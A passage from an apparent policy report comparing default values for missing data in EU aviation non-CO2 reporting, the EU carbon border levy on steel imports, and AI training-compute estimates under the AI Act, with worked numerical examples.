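The fuel figures are the highest that the standard for ordinary jet fuel allows. Aromatics and naphthalene matter because they produce soot, on which contrail ice forms. The rules are more lenient about the flight path. If some positions are missing, the airline may interpolate between the nearest recorded points in the same phase of flight and may fall back on an earlier version of the flight plan.

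Airlines can leave almost all of this to NEATS, a free tool that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, built for the scheme. The Commission's *MRV non-CO2 data collection Guidance* (2026) says that an airline may comply without supplying any data, provided it checks that the list of flights in NEATS is correct. The guidance warns that the results may be too high, and encourages airlines to supply as much of their own data as possible. Moores's *EU Calls On Airlines To Share Actual Non-CO2 Data* reports that the Commission and Eurocontrol have made the same appeal publicly.

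For 2025 and 2026 the guidance softens the fuel assumptions at the airports that EU aviation fuel law covers. Suppliers there already report some fuel properties to a central database, and the default depends on how much of the fuel has a reported value. Suppose the aromatic content of fuel at an airport averages 16%, with a standard deviation of 2 points and a highest reading of 24%. In 2026 the rule gives:

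| Share of the airport's fuel with reported aromatics | Aromatic content assumed for every departing flight |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 25% |
| 10% to 80% | 24%, the highest reported value |
| 80% or more | 20%, after excluding values more than two standard deviations from the average |

For 2025 flights, the bottom row applied from 30%. The default becomes less harsh as the records improve, somewhat like the American schedule for power-plant monitors, but here the fuel suppliers keep the records and the airlines get the benefit. A supplier has no incentive to reach 80% unless its customers press for it.

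In *Concerns and Requests Regarding Non-CO₂ MRV and Mitigation under EU ETS* (2026), Airlines for Europe (A4E), the continent's largest airline association, objects to the fuel defaults. Many large airports receive fuel by pipeline, where deliveries from several sources mix after testing. Aircraft don't stay on the ground long enough for anyone to test each tank, and suppliers aren't legally required to share their results with airlines. A4E argues that the rules penalise airlines for something they can't influence, and asks for weighted averages based on the last point where the fuel was tested.

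A4E has an interest in low figures, but its point about access to data is sound. An airline can't produce a record that only its supplier holds, however harsh the default. Legally requiring suppliers to share their test results, which A4E also requests, would address this more directly than lowering the default. The airport-level figures partly address the problem, although they still use the highest value where A4E wants an average. A4E's complaint doesn't apply to engines and loads, because an airline knows which engines it owns and how heavily it loaded each flight.

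As of February 2026, the guidance said that NEATS didn't yet use aromatics, sulphur or naphthalene in its calculations and would add them gradually, so the assumptions about these properties had no effect on the results. The engine and load assumptions already affected them.

The scheme was also running late. Reports on 2025 flights were due by 31 March 2026, but the version of NEATS that could produce them was scheduled for that same month. EBAA (2026), the European business aviation association, published a joint industry letter complaining about this timing. For 2025 and 2026, reporting covers flights within the European Economic Area and from there to Switzerland and the United Kingdom. From 2027 it extends to nearly all flights into and out of the area. The guidance allows the softer fuel rule only for 2025 and 2026.

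By 31 December 2027 the Commission must report on whether to bring non-CO2 effects further into the carbon market, and propose legislation if appropriate. Separately, Euronews' *International flights set to pay carbon costs under EU ETS review* (2026) reported in July that international flights would be charged from 2029 under the EU's review of the market.

Airlines do not yet pay for non-CO2 warming, so an airline saves no money by replacing a default value with its own data. It may still want lower totals before the Commission decides on a charge. But one airline's data hardly changes the European total, and every airline benefits if the others supply theirs. Airlines therefore have little incentive to supply better data, which is partly why A4E's warning that the Commission might base its decision on inflated figures is plausible.

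### Distance from the true value

The cases suggest that the position of the default relative to the dirtiest operators matters more than its distance from the average.

| Default | True values | Who gains by measuring |
|---|---|---|
| China, 0.03356 and later 0.03085 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule | About 0.026 to 0.028 for common coals | Nearly every plant |
| California, 0.428 tonnes per MWh | 0 for wind and hydropower, about 1 for coal | Wind, hydropower and the cleanest gas plants, but not coal |
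| Aviation, fuel with 25% aromatics | 16% in the Commission's invented example | Nobody until there is a charge, and then only airlines that can get the data |

In China, even the reduced default was above the carbon content of common coals. Raising it would have charged the remaining untested plants more and made forgery more profitable, but it would have brought few plants into testing. In California, the coal generators have no reason to identify themselves, and raising the default from 0.43 to 0.64 wouldn't give them one. The EU's border levy adds a mark-up to average defaults, and there too it matters whether the result exceeds the emissions of the dirtiest producers.

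There is much less evidence on how often companies report their own data instead of using default values than on their incentives to do so. China's tighter benchmarks suggest a move towards measurement, but the government changed its verification rules in the same period. The California estimates show where electricity generation moved, not how many importers chose to name their source. European airlines had filed no reports under the new rules before 2026, and their first choices would be a poor guide to what they would do under a charge, because the price is zero.

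## Default values in the EU carbon border levy

Since 1 January 2026 the EU has charged importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity for the greenhouse gases emitted in producing them abroad. The EU created the charge, called the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), to keep industry from moving to countries with weaker climate rules. Importers pay by buying certificates at about the price of an EU emissions allowance, which was €75.28 for the second quarter of 2026, according to the law firm briefing *EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (Van Bael & Bellis, 2026).

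Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025), an importer may declare either the actual emissions per tonne from the plant that made the goods, if an accredited verifier has checked them, or a default value that the European Commission publishes for the product and country of origin. It can use the default value without showing that actual data were unavailable. Importers of no more than 50 tonnes a year are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover electricity or hydrogen. The first paid declarations, for goods imported in 2026, are due on 30 September 2027.

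A steel importer pays the levy, but the mill holds the emissions records, as fuel suppliers do for airlines. The importer has more leverage than an airline that draws from a shared fuel tank, because it can buy from another mill or write a contract that makes the mill pay if verification fails.

### How the Commission sets the defaults

The Commission published the default values on 31 December 2025, in Implementing Regulation 2025/2621, and they applied from the next day. They began as estimates by its Joint Research Centre, using public data such as the International Energy Agency's. Almost all of the steel industry criticised the draft. Steelmakers thought the values too low, particularly for China, while importers thought them too high, especially for Indonesia.

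The Commission then compared the estimates with what importers had reported during a trial period. *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic*, an article published by the steel distributors' association EUROMETAL, reports that the Commission replaced an estimate with the 90th percentile of the reported figures if there were more than 30 data points for that product and country, the country supplied more than 3% of EU imports, and the 90th percentile was higher than the estimate. The procedure could therefore raise a default but never lower one. EUROMETAL's *EU Commission looks to update methodology for CBAM default values* reports that the Commission capped changes at 400% to limit the effect of bad data.

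The Commission marks up the default values by 10% for 2026, 20% for 2027 and 30% from 2028, except for fertilisers, where the mark-up stays at 1%. *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025), on the Norwegian legal site Europalov, reproduces the Commission's explanation that the mark-up allows for plants that emit more than their country's average. Because the Commission can't easily check data from individual foreign plants, it based the percentage on how much plants in the EU differ from the EU average. Imported electricity has no mark-up, and its default is the exporting country's five-year average.

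The regulation has two fallbacks for missing data, which is why accounts of the rule differ. If the Commission has no reliable data for a country, the default is the average emission intensity of the ten exporting countries with the highest intensities for that product. The highest single country's value applies only to precursors of unknown origin. A precursor is an input that the levy also covers, such as the steel coil in a pipe.

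*Navigating the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (Riddell and Bonnet, 2026), a guide for exporters, lists the defaults for coated flat steel, which is used in car bodies and roofing. The last column applies the 2026 formula explained below, at a price of €75 per certificate.

| Country of origin | Default before mark-up (tonnes of CO2 per tonne) | Default for 2026 | Default from 2028 | Charge per tonne of steel, 2026 |
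|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.25 | 9.075 | 10.725 | €572 |
| India | 4.28 | 4.708 | 5.564 | €244 |
| Countries without reliable data | 4.101 | 4.511 | 5.331 | €229 |
| China | 3.205 | 3.526 | 4.167 | €155 |
| Vietnam | 2.37 | 2.607 | 3.081 | €86 |
| Japan | 2.13 | 2.343 | 2.769 | €67 |

The table shows why unidentified precursors need a harsher rule. If coil of unknown origin were assigned the ten-country average, a pipe maker that bought Indonesian coil could halve the coil's assumed emissions by claiming not to know its origin. The same gap exists for whole countries, because the average of the ten highest values is below the highest of them. India would have a slightly lower default if the Commission had no reliable data on it.

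### A tonne of coated steel

EU steelmakers still receive some allowances free, so the Commission deducts a matching amount from the emissions of imports:

charge per tonne of steel = (declared emissions − benchmark × phase-in factor) × certificate price

The benchmark reflects the most efficient 10% of EU plants. The phase-in factor is 97.5% in 2026, 95% in 2027 and 90% in 2028, and falls to zero in 2034. A further correction could shrink the deduction if EU factories qualify for more free allowances than the law permits, but this example assumes it doesn't apply.

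Suppose two Vietnamese mills make coated steel in blast furnaces. The cleaner one emits 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and the dirtier one 2.8. The benchmark for this route is 1.491, and the certificate price stays at €75.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-up | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Default value | 2.607 | 2.844 | 3.081 |
| Free-allocation deduction | 1.454 | 1.416 | 1.342 |
| Charge under the default | €86 | €107 | €130 |
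| Charge on the cleaner mill's actual emissions | €41 | €44 | €49 |
| Charge on the dirtier mill's actual emissions | €101 | €104 | €109 |

The cleaner mill's customers save about €45 a tonne by using actual data in 2026 and about €81 in 2028. The dirtier mill's customers are €15 better off with the default in 2026. Actual data would save them €3 in 2027, probably less than the cost of verification on a small order, and €21 in 2028. As the mark-up rises, actual data thus becomes worthwhile for customers of dirtier mills too, although a mill emitting more than 3.08 tonnes would still gain from the default in 2028.

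The Commission applies the mark-up before subtracting the free allocation, so the payment rises by a larger percentage than the mark-up itself. In 2028 the charge would be €77 without a mark-up, and a 30% mark-up on emissions raises it by 69%. This increase will shrink towards 30% as free allocation disappears.

Choosing actual data changes the deduction as well as the emissions figure. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) requires an importer that declares default emissions to use a default benchmark too, while one that declares actual emissions must calculate the benchmark from the mill's own production steps and inputs. The example assumes a benchmark of 1.491 for the two blast-furnace mills under both methods.

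Riddell and Bonnet put the emissions of a mill that melts scrap in an electric furnace at 0.62 tonnes and its deduction at 0.109 tonnes. Switching from the default to actual data removes 1.99 tonnes of declared emissions, worth €149, but also 1.34 tonnes of deduction, worth €101, so the charge falls by €48 to €38. Riddell and Bonnet's deduction covers only the final production step, and including the crude steel's small benchmark would lower the charge by a few euros. The scrap mill emits less than a third as much as the cleaner blast-furnace mill but pays only €3 less. By 2034, with no deduction left and a certificate price of €150, the bottom of the forecast range that Riddell and Bonnet cite, the charge would be €462 using the default and €93 using the scrap mill's actual emissions.

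Riddell and Bonnet also calculate that a Vietnamese mill using direct reduced iron, a cleaner alternative to blast-furnace iron, would pay €155 under the default because its benchmark is lower. That seems to be a mistake. *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote*, an article by the price-reporting company OPIS, explains that the default tables assign each country a production route, which sets the benchmark however the steel was made. Vietnam is assigned the blast furnace, while Thailand is assigned scrap, which has a lower benchmark. Thai hot-rolled coil therefore has a lower default than Vietnamese coil (2.11 against 2.59) but a higher charge (€163 against €100 at OPIS's price of €80).

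### Errors and the coming revision

The Commission had assembled the default-value tables in a hurry. On 17 February 2026, Steel Technology's *CBAM Default Values Still Riddled with Errors Seven Weeks After Publication* (2026) reported that promised corrections had not arrived. The Commission made them in Implementing Regulation 2026/1740 of 20 July, and Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026) gives the reasoning.

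The Commission admitted to transcription mistakes in several countries' values, including Taiwan's for stainless steel. It had also left out some values, such as Zambia's for ferro-manganese, so the ten-country average, which was at least as high as the missing value, had applied instead. Some production routes were missing or wrong, which made it impossible to calculate the free-allocation deduction correctly. The Commission also deleted the columns that included the mark-up, because of rounding problems. The registry where importers file their declarations will now calculate the marked-up value.

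The corrections apply retroactively from the start of 2026. This is workable because no importer has paid yet, but anyone who agreed a price in the spring based on a wrong default may owe more or less than expected.

The Commission must revise the default values and mark-ups by December 2027. It said it would try to do so in 2026, but in July Van Bael & Bellis expected the full revision in 2027. If the Commission waits for the declarations due on 30 September 2027, it will have about three months to use them. The verified data will also come mostly from cleaner plants, so a default based on their average would be too low. Cicala and colleagues' method for correcting this needs a known industry total, but the Commission has only an estimate for foreign steel.

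### What importers did before they had to pay

From October 2023 to December 2025 importers had to report emissions but paid nothing. The European Commission's report *on the application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) describes a large move away from defaults:

| Period | Share reporting actual values |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 to mid-2024 | 8–11% of importers |
| Third and fourth quarters of 2024 | 46% of imports |
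| First quarter of 2025 | 52% of imports |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 53% of imports |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 95% of importers above 50 tonnes a year |

A legal limit, not the price of the default, caused the jump in the third quarter of 2024. The trial rules allowed unlimited use of defaults only until July 2024, and after that importers could use estimates for no more than a fifth of the emissions in complex goods. The 95% also isn't comparable with the earlier rows, because it leaves out the small importers who were most likely to use defaults.

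Nobody had to verify the trial data. OPIS understood that the Commission had used public datasets for its default values because the trial produced too little actual emissions data. With a 95% reporting rate, that shortage seems unlikely unless many of the reports were of poor quality.

The Commission also cites a study of Indian steel exporters by Vriz, Cojoianu, Fischer and Taschini. Mills with emissions near or below the EU average kept their export volumes and raised prices by 2–3%, while the prices of high-emission mills fell by about 9%. Buyers may have been anticipating the charge, but the difference could also come from other changes in the steel market that affected the two groups differently.

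The evidence for 2026 comes from trade reports, because verifiers can't start checking 2026 data until January 2027. Endow and Vlasov, analysts at the consultancy CRU, report that stainless steel importers have either relied on high defaults or cut their purchases significantly, since the verification system isn't fully working. They calculate that using actual data would make most Asian stainless steel much cheaper to import. EUROMETAL's *CBAM default-value cost seen nearing €300/t, importers warn* reports that coil importers, on a first reading of the leaked values, thought defaults could cost nearly €300 a tonne, compared with €30–60 for hot-rolled coil from lower-emission Asian mills.

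Some buyers appear to expect to use actual emissions data instead of default values. OPIS reported that an Italian company bought a shipload of Indian coil in December 2025 for about €430 a tonne. The default would add €270 a tonne, or €13.5 million for 50,000 tonnes, so the purchase makes little sense unless the buyer expected the mill to pass verification.

Default values can be cheaper for small exporters. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), written for Chinese firms, estimates that defaults may cost less than actual data for a flat-steel exporter shipping under 550 tonnes a year in 2026, or under 350 tonnes in 2034. If the exporter saved €45 a tonne by using actual data, as the cleaner Vietnamese mill does, a break-even point of 550 tonnes would imply that measurement and verification cost about €25,000 a year.

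### Averages and the dirtiest mills

The Commission added the mark-up in response to the complaint that default values based on averages undercharge high-emission mills. Whether 30% is enough depends on how the Commission set the base. If the base is the 90th percentile of the figures in trial reports, it already covers 90% of them, and adding the mark-up should cover nearly every mill. If the base is the Joint Research Centre's national average, a 30% mark-up could still leave the default below the emissions of a high-emission blast furnace in a country where most mills melt scrap.

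American producers make the opposite complaint. O'Melveny's *How the EU's New Default Emissions Values Under CBAM Impact US Exporters* (2026), a law firm's memo, quotes the Bipartisan Policy Center's finding that the defaults for US iron and steel are consistently higher than estimates by the US International Trade Commission. A conservative default should be higher than an average, so the gap alone doesn't prove an error, but it gives an average American mill good reason to produce its own data.

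Because defaults vary widely by country, exporters also have an incentive to change the official origin of their goods. The levy uses customs origin, which can differ from where the steel was melted. If finishing Indonesian steel in Vietnam gave it Vietnamese origin, its 2026 default would fall by 6.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, worth €485. Amendments under negotiation in 2026 would treat rearranging a supply chain to obtain a lower default as circumvention. One version would let the Commission temporarily apply another country's default to suspect goods.

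Using actual data lets a steel company send its cleanest output to Europe and sell the rest at home, much like California's contract swaps. The climate campaign group Sandbag (2024) argues that letting importers choose between actual and default values encourages this. The EU limits it within a single plant by requiring a mill that makes the same product by two routes to report the weighted average. A company with two plants can still export from the cleaner one.

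Neder estimates that, once free allocation has ended, the levy on China's goods would be €1,385 million a year if exports have the national average emissions intensity, but €303 million if the lowest-carbon products go to Europe. The covered exports equal only 0.8% of the country's flat-steel output, so a few clean plants could supply nearly all of them without any change at the other mills.

Sandbag has proposed using default values for every import and setting them lower than they are now. Importers would no longer need verifiers and would know their levy costs when they bought the goods, and small importers would lose less to fixed costs. But a mill abroad would gain nothing under the levy from becoming cleaner, and a uniform charge on California's electricity imports has the same drawback. In 2025, EU lawmakers kept the choice between default values and verified emissions data.

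### Too few verifiers

Even a mill with perfect records needs a verifier accredited by a body in an EU member state, and the verifier must visit the site in the first year. Van Bael & Bellis reported in July 2026 that only seven member states had agreed to accredit verifiers from outside the EU, and only four of them (Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden) were accepting applications. One EU verifier told OPIS that the accreditation bodies were already close to capacity and unlikely to accredit many foreign verifiers. A Chinese consultant added that steelmakers could break China's security laws by giving foreign inspectors unrestricted access. Some European traders estimated that default values could be used for as much as 80% of imported emissions.

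The Commission gave the expected shortage of verifiers as one reason for phasing in the mark-up. The phase-in is sensible, because a punitive default value can't improve the records of a mill that already keeps good ones and is waiting for a verifier. The supply of verifiers may also be growing. According to Neder, those already accredited for the EU's emissions trading system will get fast-track approval and can entrust work to Chinese firms. But the mark-up rises on fixed dates, whether or not there are enough verifiers. Tying each increase to the number of working verifiers, or to typical waiting times, would be fairer.

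### Poorer exporters

The Commission's modelling suggests that the levy will reduce the combined GDP of the least developed countries by less than 0.01% by 2035. A country that sells a single metal to Europe could still lose heavily, and the figure doesn't measure the burden of producing data, which falls hardest on small exporters.

The errors in the published tables also affected poor countries. Zambia, Liberia and Zimbabwe were among the countries with missing values, so the ten-country average applied to their goods until July. Their exporters were the least likely to have verified data to use instead.

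Using a default also limits the deduction for carbon prices paid in the producer's country. An importer that declares actual emissions can deduct what the producer paid, but one that declares a default can deduct only a standard price for that country, which the Commission may publish from 2027. A firm in a country with a new carbon tax could therefore pay twice for the same emissions if it can't afford verification and the Commission hasn't published a price.

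Exempting poor countries would remove the burden, but it would also make them attractive places to finish steel from elsewhere. Paying for verification would keep the incentive to measure. For example, the EU could cover the cost of a first site visit for exporters in the least developed countries.

### Is a punitive default lawful?

World trade rules forbid a government from taxing imports more heavily than similar domestic goods, or from treating one trading partner's goods worse than another's. They allow exceptions for environmental measures that don't discriminate arbitrarily. Russia opened a dispute over the levy at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. Two older cases are directly relevant to default values.

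In 1987 a trade panel examined an American tax on imported chemicals. The tax depended on the ingredients, and importers who didn't declare them faced a penalty rate of 5% of the product's value. The panel considered that this penalty would break the rule on equal taxation, but it didn't condemn the law because the US Treasury could instead charge what the chemical would owe if its maker had used the predominant production method. This suggests that a default is more likely to survive a trade challenge if it estimates the tax actually due.

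The other case concerned American rules on gasoline quality. Domestic refiners could be judged against their own past data, but most foreign gasoline had to meet an average standard, because the US government said it couldn't reliably check foreign refiners' records. In 1996 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against the United States, partly because the US hadn't seriously tried to arrange checks with the governments concerned. A major difference is that the EU's levy accepts foreign plants' own data. The ruling would become more relevant if a shortage of verifiers prevented plants in some countries from using their own data.

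The Commission's stated reasons fit these rulings. It presents the mark-up as an allowance for plants with above-average emissions and says that the defaults must be proportionate. Riddell and Bonnet, however, describe the defaults as deliberately high to encourage reporting of actual emissions. The Commission's justification is weakest where the base is already the 90th percentile of reported emissions, because that base allows for dirtier plants and the mark-up counts the same variation twice. A challenger could also question whether the spread among EU plants is a fair measure of the spread among Indian ones.

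The EU can reply that its own factories also face conservative estimates when their data are missing. But an EU plant's estimate starts from evidence about that plant, whereas the importer's default starts from a national figure.

### The British levy

The United Kingdom's border levy starts on 1 January 2027 and covers the same goods as the EU's, except electricity. In the design the government announced in October 2024, each product has one default value for all countries, which is the average emissions intensity of Britain's main trading partners, weighted by how much they produce.

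A single default for all countries removes the reason to route steel through a country with a lower one, and it avoids the charge that Britain favours some trading partners. But it gives mills much less incentive to measure their emissions. Suppose the default for coated steel were 2.5 tonnes. An Indian mill emitting 4.28 tonnes, the EU's figure for India before the mark-up, would pay for 42% less than it emits, and its customers would lose money by asking for its data. In the EU, the same mill would face a default of 5.56 tonnes from 2028 and benefit from verification. Mills below 2.5 tonnes would report to both Britain and the EU, while dirtier ones might use verified data for the EU and the default for Britain. If Britain accepted the EU's verification reports, clean mills would save the cost of a second check, and the British government could learn which exporters had verified data and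 chosen not to use them.

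## Estimating training compute when records are incomplete

The EU publishes default emissions values for almost every kind of steel, for use when an importer can't document the actual emissions. For AI models, it publishes two formulas and leaves developers to fill in any missing numbers. The formulas appear in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission hadn't yet asked the European standards bodies for more formal standards on general-purpose models.

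### The hardware formula and the model formula

The hardware formula counts what the chips did:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum, and utilisation is the share of it that the developer achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates compute for each period and adds up the results.

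The model formula starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

One formula estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or word fragments) and then by 6. Erben and colleagues explain that running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only the active ones count. The formula leaves out some operations that grow with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

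A developer may use either formula, or another method of its choice. Erben and colleagues want regulators to require both, so that one can serve as a check on the other. But the check is weaker than it looks. They define utilisation as the speed at which the chips processed tokens, divided by the fastest speed possible for that model on those chips:

utilisation = (6 × parameters × training tokens) ÷ (number of chips × time × peak speed)

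If a developer calculates utilisation from its token count and puts it into the hardware formula, the number of chips, time and peak speed cancel out, leaving the model formula. The two estimates will therefore agree even when the token count is wrong. Comparing them is a useful check only if the utilisation figure came from another source, such as a speed test. A developer that has lost its utilisation log can still reconstruct the average from the token count.

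### Which records go missing

| Input | Record that supports it | If the developer loses the record |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Cluster specifications for each phase of training | Purchase or rental invoices should give the number |
| Time | Start and end dates of each phase | Cloud bills or electricity use can give the hours |
| Peak speed | Manufacturer's datasheet and the number format used | The datasheet is public, but the format isn't |
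| Utilisation | Measurements covering the whole run | A cloud provider may have rough data; otherwise nobody else has a copy |
| Parameters | Model architecture, including which parameters are active | The finished model still contains them |
| Training tokens | Data statistics for each phase | The stored dataset shows its size, but not how often the developer used it |

Erben and colleagues would have developers keep the cluster specifications, measured utilisation rates and those predicted from test runs, the training time, the architecture, and a written account of the estimation method and its assumptions. For the model formula, they would also require statistics on the training data. They would let developers submit averages instead of a log for every chip, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips a hardware component fails about every 30 minutes and the individual logs become unwieldy.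 But an outsider can't check an average after the developer has deleted the logs used to calculate it.

Some missing records hardly affect the estimate. During the training of Llama 3, chips failed about every three hours, but this cut utilisation by only an estimated 1%. A missing record of how often the developer reused its data can make the estimate far too low. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained with 164 passes over 61 billion tokens. The model formula gives about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, above the threshold for a general-purpose model. Someone who had the dataset but didn't know about the repeats would get 9.5 × 10^20. A model's size alone doesn't determine its training compute. Another of the examples has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so it took about 1.7 times as much compute as one with 3.8 billion parameters trained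 on 3.3 trillion.

Records of fine-tuning compute are easy to lose because fine-tuning often consists of many small jobs spread over months. The amount of compute also varies too much for a standard allowance to work. Erben and colleagues calculate that one fine-tuning technique used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP on the open model Tülu 405B, roughly 0.001% of the compute used to train the original model. They also cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training.

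Compute used to update a model after release counts toward its total, because the Commission treats everything a developer later builds from the same large pre-training run as the same model. A model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP before release and then received three updates of 10^24 FLOP each would pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP with the third update. The developer would need good records of all three updates to notice.

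### Discarded synthetic data

Developers must also count the compute they use to generate synthetic training data toward the 10^25 threshold, unless the data are publicly accessible. The Commission includes data that developers generate and then discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues would have excluded most synthetic data, partly because an auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains any, or which model generated it. The Commission's rule follows the preamble to the AI Act more closely, but it is harder to document.

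Generating data that is later discarded can account for most of the total compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because the model's weights are not adjusted afterwards. For example, a model with 200 billion parameters might write its own synthetic data, of which the developer keeps one token in ten.

| Stage | Tokens | Operations per parameter | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
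| Pre-training | 6 trillion | 6 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Generating the data it keeps | 1 trillion | 2 | 0.4 × 10^24 |
| Generating the data it discards | 9 trillion | 2 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Training on the data it keeps | 1 trillion | 6 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Total | | | 12.4 × 10^24 |

The developer will store the trillion tokens it trained on but has little reason to store, or even count, the nine trillion it rejected. Without that count, the total comes to 8.8 × 10^24, and the model seems to fall below 10^25. The developer could apparently get the same result by publishing the data it kept, since the guidelines exempt synthetic data that anyone can obtain.

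*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI after training, points out that none of the compute thresholds it lists attaches any duty to inference, the computation a finished model does to answer requests. Generating synthetic data is also inference, but it counts toward training compute when the data is used for training. Chip logs alone therefore can't show which hours of inference to count, so the developer also needs a record of what it did with the output.

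### One lost log

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. The Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second for this chip, so at full speed the run would come to

20,000 × 7,776,000 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 = 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

According to Erben and colleagues, chips typically run at 20% to 60% of their peak speed when training a language model. The chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish.

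| Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 35% | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| 100% | 1.5 × 10^26 |

California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26, which this run passes if utilisation is above 65%. If a log shows 35% utilisation, the model is well below the threshold. If the log is missing, the result depends on what utilisation the regulator lets the developer assume. Any figure in the typical range keeps the model below 10^26, while assuming full speed puts it above. With 30,000 chips, the typical range would extend from below the threshold to above it, since 35% gives 8.1 × 10^25 and 60% gives 1.4 × 10^26.

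The missing log does not affect whether the run exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25, because the run would do so even at a utilisation of 6.5%. The log would matter if the EU raised the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues advise.

In two of its own examples, the Commission assumes a utilisation rate of 50% where the actual rate is missing. One is an image model for which the available record was a total of 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. At 50%, the result is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the 10^23 threshold for a general-purpose model. At 44%, it would be just under. Fifty per cent is towards the top of the typical range, but utilisation can be higher, and the Commission doesn't present 50% as a default for others to use.

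Monitoring software often uses "utilisation" to mean the share of time in which a chip is doing any work, rather than the share of its peak speed that it reaches. A chip can be busy 95% of the time and still reach only 35% of its peak speed. Busy time is therefore useful as an upper limit but would be far too high as a best estimate.

### The 30% margin

Under the guidelines, an estimate is acceptable if, in the developer's best judgement, the true figure is within 30% of it. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, especially before training has finished. Developers must estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining any approximations. If it doesn't, they must keep monitoring their compute but send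 the Commission nothing. The Commission therefore has no early estimate to compare with later records when a developer expects to stay just below the threshold.

The margin allows for honest error in both directions. A developer whose best estimate is 9 × 10^24 has no duty to notify, although by the Commission's standard the true figure could be 1.17 × 10^25. In its guidelines, the Commission asks developers to document their uncertainties but does not ask them to add a safety margin for them, which operators in the EU's carbon market must do.

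Applying the carbon-market approach to compute takes an extra assumption, because the Commission attaches no probability to its 30% margin. If 30% marks the edge of a 95% confidence interval, one standard deviation is about 15%, and adding two raises the estimate by roughly 30%. The developer with a best estimate of 9 × 10^24 would then report 1.2 × 10^25 and notify. Its effective threshold would be 7.7 × 10^24. A developer that could show its estimate was accurate to within 5% would have an effective threshold of 9.5 × 10^24.

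It isn't clear that 30% is the right size. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions from training AI models, also assumes a 30% error in FLOP figures, along with 20% for hardware and 10% for the electricity supply. It attributes about 66% of the overall uncertainty in emissions to FLOP figures, 27% to hardware and 7% to electricity, and cites the scarcity of published data about models as the reason. But these shares mostly follow from the assumed errors, whose squares alone give 64%, 29% and 7%. A comparison of 23 models by the research group Epoch AI, reproduced by Erben and colleagues, provides better evidence. The hardware and model formulas gave results that differed by a factor of about 1.4. Developers have better data than outside researchers, so their errors should be smaller, but this is hard to confirm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes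 that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify the training compute that developers report.

### Averaging two estimates

The study by Erben and colleagues suggests combining the two formulas by taking the harmonic mean, which for two estimates is

2 × first × second ÷ (first + second)

Taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates is said to make the result more robust. It also gives a lower figure than the ordinary average whenever the estimates differ. If the model formula gives 0.7 × 10^25 and the hardware formula gives 1.4 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is about 0.93 × 10^25 and the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues report that gaps of up to a factor of two between the two estimates can occur without any dishonesty.

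| Rule | Reported figure (× 10^25 FLOP) | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 0.93 | No |
| Ordinary average | 1.05 | Yes |
| Harmonic mean plus 30% | 1.21 | Yes |
| Higher of the two | 1.40 | Yes |

The last row is closest to carbon-market practice, where an operator with too few laboratory samples to calculate a standard deviation must use the highest sample result.

The harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower estimate, which is useful when the main risk is overcounting, as when other jobs shared the chips and the hardware formula includes their compute. A regulator worried about missing records is more concerned with undercounting. An estimate that leaves out fine-tuning or discarded data will be the lower one, and the harmonic mean can never be more than twice the lower estimate. Suppose a developer's hardware records imply 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but it has token counts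 for only part of the work and gets 0.4 × 10^25 from the model formula. The harmonic mean is 0.71 × 10^25, which puts the model below the threshold. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This 7.5-fold gap would not qualify, although a regulator could still ask the developer to justify both numbers.

Elsewhere in the same study, Erben and colleagues accept a possible overestimate. Chips run faster when they store numbers with fewer digits, and halving the length of the format roughly doubles the peak speed. When jobs in different formats share the same chips and the logs can't separate them, they recommend using the peak speed of the shortest format. The same reasoning would favour the higher of two conflicting estimates.

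### Modifying a model of unknown size

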